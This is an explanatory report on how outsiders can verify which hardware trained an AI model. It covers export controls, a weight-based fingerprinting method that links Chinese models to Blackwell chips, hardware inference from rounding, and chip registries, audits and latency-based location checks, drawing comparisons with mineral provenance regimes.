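# Verifying which hardware trained an AI model, with lessons from mineral provenance regimes

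## What does a claim about training hardware say, and who needs it checked?

A provenance claim is a statement about where a thing came from and who handled it. In AI, one such claim is about which computer chips trained a model. Developers make this claim in technical papers and governments make it when they accuse foreign companies, but outsiders can rarely check it in either case.

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that it had trained V3, a large language model, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It reported using 2.788 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour) at a cost of $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1-405B, a model of similar or lower ability, took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100 chips, and notes that some people doubted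 DeepSeek's numbers. The type of chip mattered as much as the count because US rules kept the H100 out of China. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for the Chinese market, and could sell it there until the US barred it too in late 2023. A Chinese company could therefore have bought H800s lawfully before then, but could hardly have done so with H100s.

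### Chips, training runs and weights

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once. Most of those in dispute are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The H100, H200 and H800 belong to the Hopper generation, and the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 to its successor, Blackwell. A model's weights are the numbers, 671 billion of them in DeepSeek's V3, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts with initialization, when the developer fills the weights with random-looking values. The chips then repeatedly compute the model's guess at the next piece of a text, measure the error, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). This is too much work for one chip, so DeepSeek put eight in each server and connected 256 servers with a fast network. Developers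 save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run and at its end. DeepSeek published V3's checkpoints for anyone to download, but a checkpoint carries no reliable label naming the chips used to train it.

Some checking is possible from a desk. DeepSeek reported 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. Multiplied by 14.8, that gives the 2.664 million hours it reported for the main phase of training, and 2,048 chips would need about 54 days to supply them, which fits its statement that this phase took less than two months. A separate estimate starts from the model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, and V3 uses 37 billion weights on any one token:

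6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) divides an estimate of this sort by the speed of a chip running at 35% of its maximum and gets 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3. The engineering also fits, since DeepSeek's staff sent each token to at most four servers because the links between servers ran at less than a third of the speed of the links inside them.

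This evidence makes the claim plausible, but it would look much the same if DeepSeek had owned some H800s, tuned its software on them, and run part of the training on H100s, which do the arithmetic equally fast.

### The four links in the claim

To confirm DeepSeek's sentence, an outsider would have to establish four things, and any of them could be false while the others were true.

A claim about training hardware is true only if the chip is the product its owner names. An invoice that lists an H800 doesn't prove that the chip is one, so somebody has to test the hardware. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to sample each batch of certain exports to China and check that the chips perform as the exporter described.

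The records must also be right about where the chip was and who held it. Renting complicates this because a company can train a model over a network on chips it never owned, in a country where it has no office. The purchase records will then show only the chips' owner.

The chip must also have run this particular job. A data hall with 2,048 H800s shows only that DeepSeek could have trained V3 there. Logs of the run would be better evidence, but the developer writes them and could falsify them.

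Last, the job must have produced these weights. A developer could run a genuine job on the declared chips and publish a checkpoint made elsewhere. Repeating the whole run would not settle the matter because identical code and data can yield different weights each time, as Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*.

### "These chips", "only these chips", "not those chips"

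Claims about hardware also differ in strength. U is the set of chips that did the training, D is the set the developer declares, and B is the set the developer was not allowed to have.

| Claim | Meaning | What a checker must examine |
|---|---|---|
| These chips were used | D ⊆ U: every declared chip took part | The declared chips |
| Only these chips were used | U ⊆ D: no undeclared chip took part | Every other place where training could have happened |
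| Those chips were not used | U and B have no member in common | Every place where a barred chip could have been at work |

Establishing the four links for the declared chips is enough to prove the claim "these chips were used". The evidence is all in one place, and the owner has every reason to produce it. The claim "only these chips were used" also concerns hardware outside the declared cluster, so no amount of documentation about that cluster can prove it. Showing that the declared cluster could have supplied all the computing needed helps a little, because it leaves less room for undeclared chips. But the estimate for V3 ranges from 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and an undeclared cluster of several hundred would fit within that range.

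*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem the same way. For declared computing, inspectors check that models were generated as their developers state. For undeclared computing, they have to account for all use of the known data centres and then show that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could do the forbidden work. Inspectors have to find a hidden data centre without the cooperation that the owner of a declared one can give.

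The claim "those chips were not used" is narrower than "only these", because the checker can ignore any undeclared chip that was lawful to own. It follows from "only these" whenever the declared list contains no barred chip. But it is still a negative claim, and it concerns the hardware that its holder would try hardest to hide. One good trace of a barred chip is enough to refute it, which is why Unemployment Labs drew attention when it reported patterns typical of Blackwell chips in the weights of newer Chinese models. The absence of a trace proves much less. V3's own weights match Hopper, which fits an H100 as well as an H800.

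Read strictly, DeepSeek's sentence makes the weakest kind of claim, though most readers probably took it to mean "only these chips". How much "only" would cover depends on what counts as training. DeepSeek said its total excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also used another of its models, R1, to improve V3's reasoning, and a count limited to V3's official training leaves out the chips that trained R1. Even if the final run used only these chips, the work it depended on may have used others.

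### Who needs the answer

Export-control enforcers want to know whether barred chips reached barred users. The United States introduced controls on AI chips for China in 2022 and later tightened them. Since November 2023, the licence requirement has also covered Chinese-headquartered companies' subsidiaries in other countries, which officials reaffirmed in May 2026 (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). The Trump administration halted sales to China itself in April 2025, then three months later let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip designed to fit the export limits (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025).

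Under the rule in force for direct sales since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers applications case by case for the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and weaker chips. The ceiling is a "total processing performance" (the bureau's measure of computing speed) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Faster chips, including Blackwell's data-centre chips, face a presumption of denial. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. The exporter must also list the remote users in China and seven other places who will have access to the chips.

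Renting was the larger gap, and the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. About 570 chips rated just under the January ceiling would reach it, little more than a quarter of the number DeepSeek declared for V3. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because of the risk of diversion (the movement of lawfully sold goods to barred buyers). American-headquartered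 companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from this requirement. The legality of earlier rentals is less clear. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call the bureau's assertions about them contestable, so proof that a Chinese model was trained on Blackwell chips would not by itself prove an offence. An enforcer would also need to know where the chips were, who held them, and when.

As of December 2026, a Chinese company can buy an H200 if the US and Chinese governments both agree, but is unlikely to get a licence for anything better. Even the H200 trade has stalled. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that shipments had stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing also restricts the imports, and some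 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for its approval.

The paperwork is of limited help in finding them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licence entries, covering December 2025 to May 2026, marked "Approved, not shipped". The chips may have shipped after the entries were made. Either way, the entries record only a permission, so nobody could use them to locate a chip today.

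Regulators have a different reason to check such claims, because some of their rules depend on how much computing a model took to train. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the use of more than 10²³ operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose. At 10²⁵ operations, the EU's AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk, a threshold the Commission describes as a way to capture the most advanced models. Providers of these models must notify the Commission and take safety and security measures. V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, falls between the two thresholds. A developer could make a run at the upper threshold look like V3 by leaving out two-thirds of its chip hours. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes two ways to estimate total operations, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters.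 Each is a useful check on the other, provided that the developer has not supplied false inputs to both.

Parties to a treaty on AI would need the strongest claim. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust that rivals are doing the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. Good documentation of a rival's declared cluster is of little use to them without some assurance that there is no second cluster, and the state giving that assurance has the means to hide one.

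Customers want to know whether the model they use is the one somebody described or audited. Aguirre and Millet give the example of an auditor who certifies one model while the provider quietly deploys another. They also expect developers to under-report how much training went into a product, even without malice, because doing so helps them compete and there is no verifiable record to prevent it.

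### What developers must disclose today

Among the rules described so far, the EU's AI Act has the most explicit duty to document training resources, but it does not specifically mention chip type. Under Article 53, as a summary of the *EU AI Act* quotes it, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. Annex XI requires it to include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of operations), the training time, "other relevant details related to the training", and the model's energy consumption. An official could perhaps read "other relevant details" as covering chip type, but a provider that reported only a number of operations and a number of days could fairly argue that it had complied. The energy figure is not an independent check, because providers that do not know it may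 derive it from the same computing figures that an inspector would want to test.

The public does not see this file. Companies that build on a model receive the information in a separate list, Annex XII of the AI Act, which starts with a general description of the model. Providers of openly licensed models are largely exempt from both lists unless the model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek's paragraph about its H800s was thus more specific about hardware than European law requires of any provider.

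American export licensing has the opposite gap. An applicant under the January rule must describe the chips in detail, including their memory and power consumption, and identify who will use them remotely, but nobody has to record which models the chips later train. European officials can ask how much computing went into a model and American officials can ask who received a chip, but neither set of rules requires a document linking a model to the chips that trained it.

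### Why minerals are a useful comparison

Other trades have faced this problem for longer. Tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, known as "conflict minerals" or 3TG, can pass from a digger to a local trader, an exporter, a smelter and several manufacturers before they end up in a phone. Rough diamonds travel from dealer to dealer in mixed parcels. The final buyer cannot tell which mine a tin bar or polished stone came from by looking at it, and relies on paperwork from earlier holders, some of whom gain by falsifying it. Someone who downloads a model is in much the same position. The chips may have passed through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before they were used for training, and the person downloading the model receives a file of numbers with a developer's statement attached.

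Mineral provenance regimes also have a track record. Companies have filed conflict-minerals reports for more than a decade, and governments have issued certificates for rough diamonds under the Kimberley Process since 2003. Investigators have had time to trace the goods and learn how traders obtained genuine papers for the wrong ore. AI training has no comparable record yet. Many of the verification technologies that Baker and colleagues review have yet to be built or to face a serious attempt to defeat them.

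## Can a model's weights show which chips made it?

A model's published weights can carry a trace of the chips that generated their starting values, even after months of training. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, published a method for recovering that trace. He used it to link six recent models from four Chinese companies to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nobody has reported a US licence for the export of such chips to China. US officials and journalists had already alleged that two of the companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, were using Blackwell chips, but had published no technical evidence. DePue worked only from files that anyone can download, so he needed no help from the developers.

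### How a core count ends up in the weights

Developers commonly use PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, to set a new model's starting weights. On a GPU, PyTorch does this with Philox, a generator that produces numbers that look random but depend entirely on a seed. An engineer who reuses the seed on the same setup gets the same numbers and can restart an experiment from the same point.

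A GPU fills billions of weights quickly by splitting the job among threads, small tasks that run side by side. The threads run on the chip's processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. A large enough job uses 2,048 threads on every core, so a chip with more cores uses more threads.

*What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) compares the threads to a team of writers filling a row of boxes. Each writer has a fixed list of numbers. Writer 1 fills box 1, writer 2 fills box 2, and after everyone has written one number, writer 1 writes the next number on their list. If a team of 48 and a team of 40 use the same lists, writer 1's second number goes in box 49 for the larger team and box 41 for the smaller one.

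The real teams are much larger:

| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

In this simplified layout, a Hopper chip and a B200 give weight number 300,000 unrelated values. The Hopper chip has only 270,336 threads, so each has already written one number by the time the chip reaches that weight. Thread 29,664 (300,000 − 270,336) therefore writes it, using the second number on its list. The B200 has enough threads to reach position 300,000 on the first pass, so thread 300,000 writes the first number on its own list.

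A GB200 would give this weight the same value as a B200. Telling the two chips apart requires a weight at a later position, such as 310,000. There, the B200 has started its second pass and thread 6,896 writes the value, while the GB200 is still on its first pass.

The first 270,336 weights are the same on all the chips in the table, so a block no larger than that can't be used to tell the chips apart. In a block of 100 million weights, those shared values make up less than 0.3%, and every later value differs between a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip. Real models are harder to check because a developer usually fills many blocks in a row from one seed, so a researcher has to work out how far each thread had got through its list of random numbers when a particular block began.

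The three Hopper products share a row in the table because they have the same number of cores. The H800's slower connections don't affect the starting values, so DePue had to rely on DeepSeek's disclosure to label V3 "H800".

### What survives training

Training changes most of the starting values but leaves some almost untouched. A language model has a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and developers often reserve rows for tokens they may add later. If a reserved token never appears in the training text, the model never makes an error that would change that row, so the row can keep its starting values almost exactly.

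Most other weights move a long way, though they keep what Unemployment Labs calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to where they began. A weak relationship can still be good evidence if there are enough weights. Suppose someone compares *n* trained weights with a set of starting values that has nothing to do with them. The correlation will not be exactly zero, but it will typically be about 1/√*n*, and statisticians call a deviation of that size one sigma. A genuine correlation *r* therefore stands out by about

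*r* × √*n* sigma.

A correlation of 0.01 would be invisible on a graph. Over 100 million weights it amounts to 100 sigma.

A model's random starting values also make it more likely to output some tokens than others before any training, and this bias remains detectable throughout training.

### Searching for the seed and the layout

DePue knew neither the seeds nor the chips, so he had to search for both together. For each candidate seed and thread count, a computer can generate the starting values that combination would have produced and compare them with what survives of them in the published weights. DePue kept the best-fitting combination and tested it, without further adjustment, on weights he had left out of the search.

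The held-out weights guard against mistaking a lucky fit for a real one. Anyone who tries enough combinations will find one that fits well by chance. On the held-out weights, that combination should score close to zero, while the true one should still match.

DePue tried roughly 6 trillion combinations and expected the best chance match among them to reach about 8 sigma. It is possible to check that figure. The probability that a single wrong combination scores above *x* sigma falls off roughly as e^(−*x*²/2). Among *N* wrong combinations, the expected number above *x* is then about *N* × e^(−*x*²/2), which drops to one when

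*x* = √(2 ln *N*).

For *N* = 6 × 10¹², ln *N* is 29.4 and the formula gives 7.7, close to DePue's 8.

DePue's best match for each of the six models scored at least 49 sigma, and the highest scored 1,385. The weakest single test he reports scored 20 sigma. By the same formula, someone would have to try about 10⁸⁷ combinations to expect a 20-sigma match by luck. These scores rule out chance, but they don't rule out a mistaken idea about how the chips lay out their numbers, or another machine that uses the same layout.

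DePue dealt with the first of these by running PyTorch on real chips. Antipov (2026) reports the results in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab. On a B300, DePue reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched bit for bit. He could not reproduce them on an H100. For Moonshot's Kimi K3 he had only 13 surviving rows, and he reproduced all of them on a GB200 from the seed he had recovered. Thirteen rows is a small sample, but each row in a model of this size holds thousands of numbers. He has not reported the same physical test for the other four models.

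### Which models matched

| Model | Developer | Released | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

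These are probably five findings, not six, because Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as Kimi K3. DePue thinks K3.1-Pro may be a copy of K3 with some further training.

Earlier models from all four companies match Hopper. DeepSeek's change came between V3 in December 2024 and V4 in April 2026, and Moonshot's between Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which it posted six weeks before K3, consists mostly of weights from the Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. K3 matches the GB200 or GB300, so Moonshot seems to have had access to two kinds of Blackwell machine.

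Several other recent models match Hopper, so it is unlikely that the method simply labels newer models as Blackwell, perhaps because of some change in software. MiniMax's M2.7, which matches Hopper, came out in the same month as DeepSeek's V4 models. Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash, from August, also matches Hopper, as do the newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. He found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. This fits Meituan's statement that it trained the model on specialised AI chips of another kind.

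DePue also had 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware, and his reading agreed with the developer every time. This is a good record, but the sample is small. Even if the 24 cases were independent, a method that was wrong about one time in nine would have a roughly 6% chance of getting them all right. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra is one of the more useful cases, because Nvidia named the GB200 for one phase of its training and the weights show the same 152-core layout that DePue found in K3. Confidence in the six Blackwell readings has to come mostly from the sigma figures and the physical tests, with the known cases as support.

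### Why chips round differently, and the test against AMD

DePue did find another chip that can produce the same layouts, AMD's MI300X, which competes with Nvidia's data-centre chips. He confirmed that when an operator sets it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, it distributes the starting values just as a Blackwell chip does. To tell the two makers' chips apart, he looked at a different kind of trace, left by rounding.

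A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each operation to fit, so the order of the operations can affect the answer. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chip that can store results only as whole numbers. Suppose it has to add 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5. If it adds 100.4 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.8 to 101, then adds 0.5 and rounds 101.5 to 102. If it adds 0.4 and 0.5 first, it rounds 0.9 to 1, then adds 100.4 and rounds 101.4 to 101.

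Real chips keep many more digits, so the discrepancies are tiny, but the cause is the same. A GPU computes a long sum by splitting it into pieces and adding them in parallel, and chips with different designs split it differently. They may also keep different numbers of digits in intermediate results, or use different shortcuts to approximate a function. The software that plans a calculation may also rearrange or merge steps to suit the chip.

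Nvidia and AMD chips occasionally produce starting values that differ in the last digits, even with the same seed and layout. DePue found 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash on which the two makers' chips would differ. The published weights matched the Nvidia result in 363 cases, the AMD result in none, and neither in 14. An AMD cluster seems very unlikely to have produced this pattern.

The same test did not settle the matter for the other five models. DePue considers AMD chips very unlikely for these models, because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way that happened to imitate Blackwell. This seems right, but it is a judgement about engineers' habits and much weaker evidence than the count of 363 to none. Using AMD chips would not necessarily clear the companies, because the US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China. The difference could still matter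 legally, because the January 2026 rule is less strict for AMD's later MI325X and weaker chips than for Blackwell.

### From starting weights to a training run

Unlike an invoice, DePue's evidence links a type of chip to the published weights, but only to the step when the developer first created them. A company could set the initial weights on one machine and train the model on another, or on a mixture of machines. DePue acknowledges that the trace supports the inference about training without proving it. His list of main findings is less careful and says the models read as "Blackwell-trained". According to Owen, the news site TechCrunch went further and reported that the companies had trained the models on the restricted chips.

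The inference is still fairly good. Developers normally disclose the hardware they trained on, so if companies often started a model on one generation of chip and trained it on another, some of the readings in the 24 known cases should have been wrong. Also, a company that wanted to conceal its Blackwell chips would create the starting weights on Hopper and train on Blackwell, not the other way around.

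For the same reason, a Hopper reading is weaker evidence about training than a Blackwell reading. The results for Alibaba, Tencent and the others show what hardware those companies started their models on, but don't rule out later training on newer hardware. Even a correct reading may cover only part of a model's training, as with Nemotron-3 Ultra, for which Nvidia named the GB200 for one phase.

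DePue also estimated how many Blackwell chips each run would have needed, on the assumption that the companies trained the models on the chips that initialized them. He used the same arithmetic as for DeepSeek-V3:

chips = (6 × active weights × training tokens) ÷ (chip speed × 0.35 × seconds of training).

The 0.35 allows for chips running below their maximum speed. For V3, the numerator is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A Hopper chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 54 days is about 4.7 million seconds, so the estimate is about 2,000 chips. This is close to the declared 2,048, but the 54 days come from DeepSeek's own figures, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears. Hopper chips also run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and using that speed would halve the estimate.

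For the newer models DePue had to assume the length of the run as well. He used two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and arrived at wide ranges:

| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
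| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

The top of each range is 8 to 18 times the bottom. The best estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, yet Antipov, writing four days after publication, gave a total of about 12,000, with some 4,500 for Kimi K3 alone. DePue may have revised his figures in the meantime. He puts the cost of the five clusters at more than half a billion dollars, using a price of $70,000 per chip that he worked out from a press report about a single installation in Malaysia. He has said he has little confidence in these numbers. The estimates suggest that the companies had the use of whole data halls, if they did train on Blackwell, but an enforcer could not use the estimates to work out how many chips had gone missing from a shipment.

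The weights don't show where the chips were or who owned them. Chinese companies can rent Blackwell machines abroad, and Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, has said that Moonshot gained access to restricted chips in Thailand. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, on processors in Johor, Malaysia, that are there "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". The American rules against such remote use came after all six models were released; Wright's *The Nvidia Scandal Is Only Half the Story of China’s AI Workarounds* (2026) dates them to 16 November. A Blackwell trace could therefore come from smuggled chips or from an ordinary rental, and an investigator would need other evidence to tell which.

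DePue's method also requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on models that companies only sell access to over the internet, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models. An inspector with legal powers could demand the weights, but the check would then depend on the developer handing over the right ones.

Other researchers can repeat part of the work because DePue posted his checking code and samples of the weights online. Antipov reported that, as of 16 November, nobody had independently confirmed all of the conclusions. No replication seems to have appeared since, and Nvidia does not appear to have replied publicly. Until someone outside Unemployment Labs repeats the search, the result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash deserves the most confidence because both a physical reproduction and the test against AMD support it. The result for Kimi K3 comes next because only a physical reproduction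 supports it.

The method may also work less well in future. DePue examined models whose developers probably didn't know that the starting values could identify a chip. Now that they know, they may hide this fingerprint, or it may disappear when they change their software for unrelated reasons. If so, the lack of a Blackwell fingerprint in a new model will be very weak evidence that Blackwell chips weren't used.

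### Identifying the chip that runs a model

Rounding can also reveal which chip a model is running on. Zhang and colleagues developed their methods for customers who pay for a model on a particular chip, such as an H100, and suspect that the provider is using cheaper hardware. They assume that the customer can rent every type of hardware the provider might be using and run the model on each to learn what its outputs look like.

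One of their methods adjusts an image little by little until a model labels it differently on two setups. In a test of number formats, for example, a model labeled the same picture a frog in one format and a plane in another. The customer sends such an image to the provider and sees which label comes back. This worked for image classifiers but not for large language models, where the search for suitable inputs was unstable and needed too much memory.

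For language models, they looked at the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. They prompted the model to produce random words, collected the highest scores at each step, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the patterns that each chip leaves in the digits. With access to the model's weights, they could tell real GPUs apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. Without that access, accuracy was at best three times that of a random guess. With ten candidates, that would be 30%, which is weak grounds for accusing a supplier.

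Like DePue, they could not tell apart chips that do arithmetic the same way. In the image tests, they distinguished Nvidia's A100 perfectly from two older chips, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, but could not tell those two from each other.

These methods rely on rounding being consistent, and it mostly is. If the hardware, software and all settings stay the same, a model nearly always gives the same output down to the last bit. A checker with identical hardware can therefore rerun a request and detect, for instance, that the provider compressed the weights differently than agreed. Some changes leave no trace even on identical hardware, such as a change in the number of prompts the machine reads at once. A checker with a different type of chip can still detect a different compression method or a different algorithm for a major step of the calculation. But it can't distinguish smaller discrepancies,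 such as those from splitting a sum among several chips, from the differences between the two types of hardware.

Keeping everything else the same is hard. *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From* (Ronan, 2026) examined models running on Blackwell chips and always picking the most probable next token, a setting widely treated as repeatable. It traced differences in the results to the order in which requests arrived, stored files of compiled code, the individual device and the state of the server. A customer can't see any of these from outside, and would have to account for all of them before concluding that a mismatch meant the wrong chip was used.

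These techniques identify the hardware a model is running on now. If a company trained a model on Blackwell chips and a provider now runs it on H100s, the rounding in its answers will match the H100. Rounding also affects training, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* notes that two runs with the same seed and data order can produce different weights on different types of GPU. But the effects of rounding accumulate over many steps, and nobody has a way to identify the type of chip from the final weights without a second run for comparison.

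## Can chips be tracked after they are sold?

A trace in a model's weights can identify a type of chip, but an investigator also needs to know where the chip was and who had it. Sellers could track this from the day a chip leaves the factory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that US export controls rest on the assumption that officials can check who has a chip after the sale and notice when a buyer passes it on through a third country. The controls give officials no way to do either. Proposals for tracking chips range from a list of serial numbers to a signed reply from the chip.

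### Registries, declarations and audits

A registry would be the least demanding way to track chips. The maker would report each chip's serial number and first buyer to a government office, and each later owner would report any sale or move. If police then seized a crate of H100s at a port, they could look up who was supposed to have them. Without a seizure, the registry would do little against smuggling because it would hold only what owners report, and a smuggler could keep listing the chips as being in Malaysia after moving them elsewhere.

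The Chip Security Act, a bill that may soon become US law, would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every advanced chip exported. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that Congress should require the record because it would help enforcers now and could later help verify a treaty. A possible treaty is a good reason to start early, because a registry that opened in 2030 would have no reliable entries for chips sold before then, and those are the chips a government could hide most easily.

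Company declarations are more demanding, because somebody has to sign them. Under a July 2025 draft of the bill, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a company headquartered in the United States, or one of its subsidiaries, would periodically certify that it could account for all its chips. The Commerce Department would accept the certificate only if the company had continuous and secure control of them. An American cloud company with its own data halls in Malaysia might qualify, but a Malaysian company with the same chips would not. The distinction makes some sense, since American courts could easily reach an American company that lied.

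Nvidia also reportedly demands information from neoclouds, newer cloud companies that buy its GPUs and rent them out. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report that Nvidia won't allocate chips to neoclouds until they name their own customers and say how much computing each one needs. Nvidia has not published these requirements. A neocloud could leave a customer off the list, but it would risk losing its supply of scarce chips if Nvidia found out.

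In an on-site audit, auditors visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with the records. This is better evidence than a declaration, provided the owner can't prepare for it. The Chip Security Act refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that the word allows visits on a fixed schedule. Owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice.

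In a smuggling case, the evidence is more likely to be an empty rack. An owner who has resold the chips would need to fill the rack before the auditors' visit, perhaps with borrowed chips or with servers that only look right. Auditors who read every serial number electronically would catch a crude substitution, but even a clean result would show only that the chips were there that day.

### How a location check works

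Location verification relies on a measurement rather than the owner's word. A trusted computer at a known address, which the July 2025 draft calls a "landmark server", sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key built in by its manufacturer and sends back the signature. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the matching public key. A valid signature means that this particular chip replied, unless someone has copied its key.

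The number has to be new and unpredictable each time. Otherwise the owner could have the chip sign a long list of numbers in advance, store the replies on an ordinary computer near the server, and ship the chip to China.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. The signal has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 km:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round trip in milliseconds.

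Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The reply time rules out Shenzhen but doesn't confirm Johor, because the chip could also be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore.

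The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If the checker knew that signing always took at least 4 milliseconds, they could subtract that time and shrink the radius to 600 km. They can't safely subtract delays that an owner might remove with a better connection.

The fibre figure is also slightly generous to the checker. Radio signals travel through air at close to 300,000 km a second, so an owner with a private radio link could answer faster than fibre allows. A cautious checker would therefore use 150 km per millisecond:

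| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be, through fibre | Farthest the chip can be, at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 ms | 32 km | 48 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |
| 200 ms | Anywhere on Earth | Anywhere on Earth |

The 10-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen on either assumption. The last row shows why the server has to be in the chip's region. A 200-millisecond reply from Johor to a server in Virginia would not narrow down the chip's location at all. Several servers in different cities can narrow the area, since the chip must lie inside all their circles.

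Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That distance adds about a third of a millisecond to a signal's round trip through optical fibre. Central Singapore and the city of Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, are less than 20 miles apart. The check can easily distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in mainland China, but it can't show whether a chip is in the building named on its export licence or in another one across town.

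### Ways to fool or avoid the check

Timing a chip's replies to a server is a hard location check to cheat because the chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A delay makes the chip look farther away, which doesn't help an owner who wants a chip in Shenzhen to appear to be in Johor. That owner would have to copy the secret key out of the chip and answer from a computer near the server, or tamper with the server itself.

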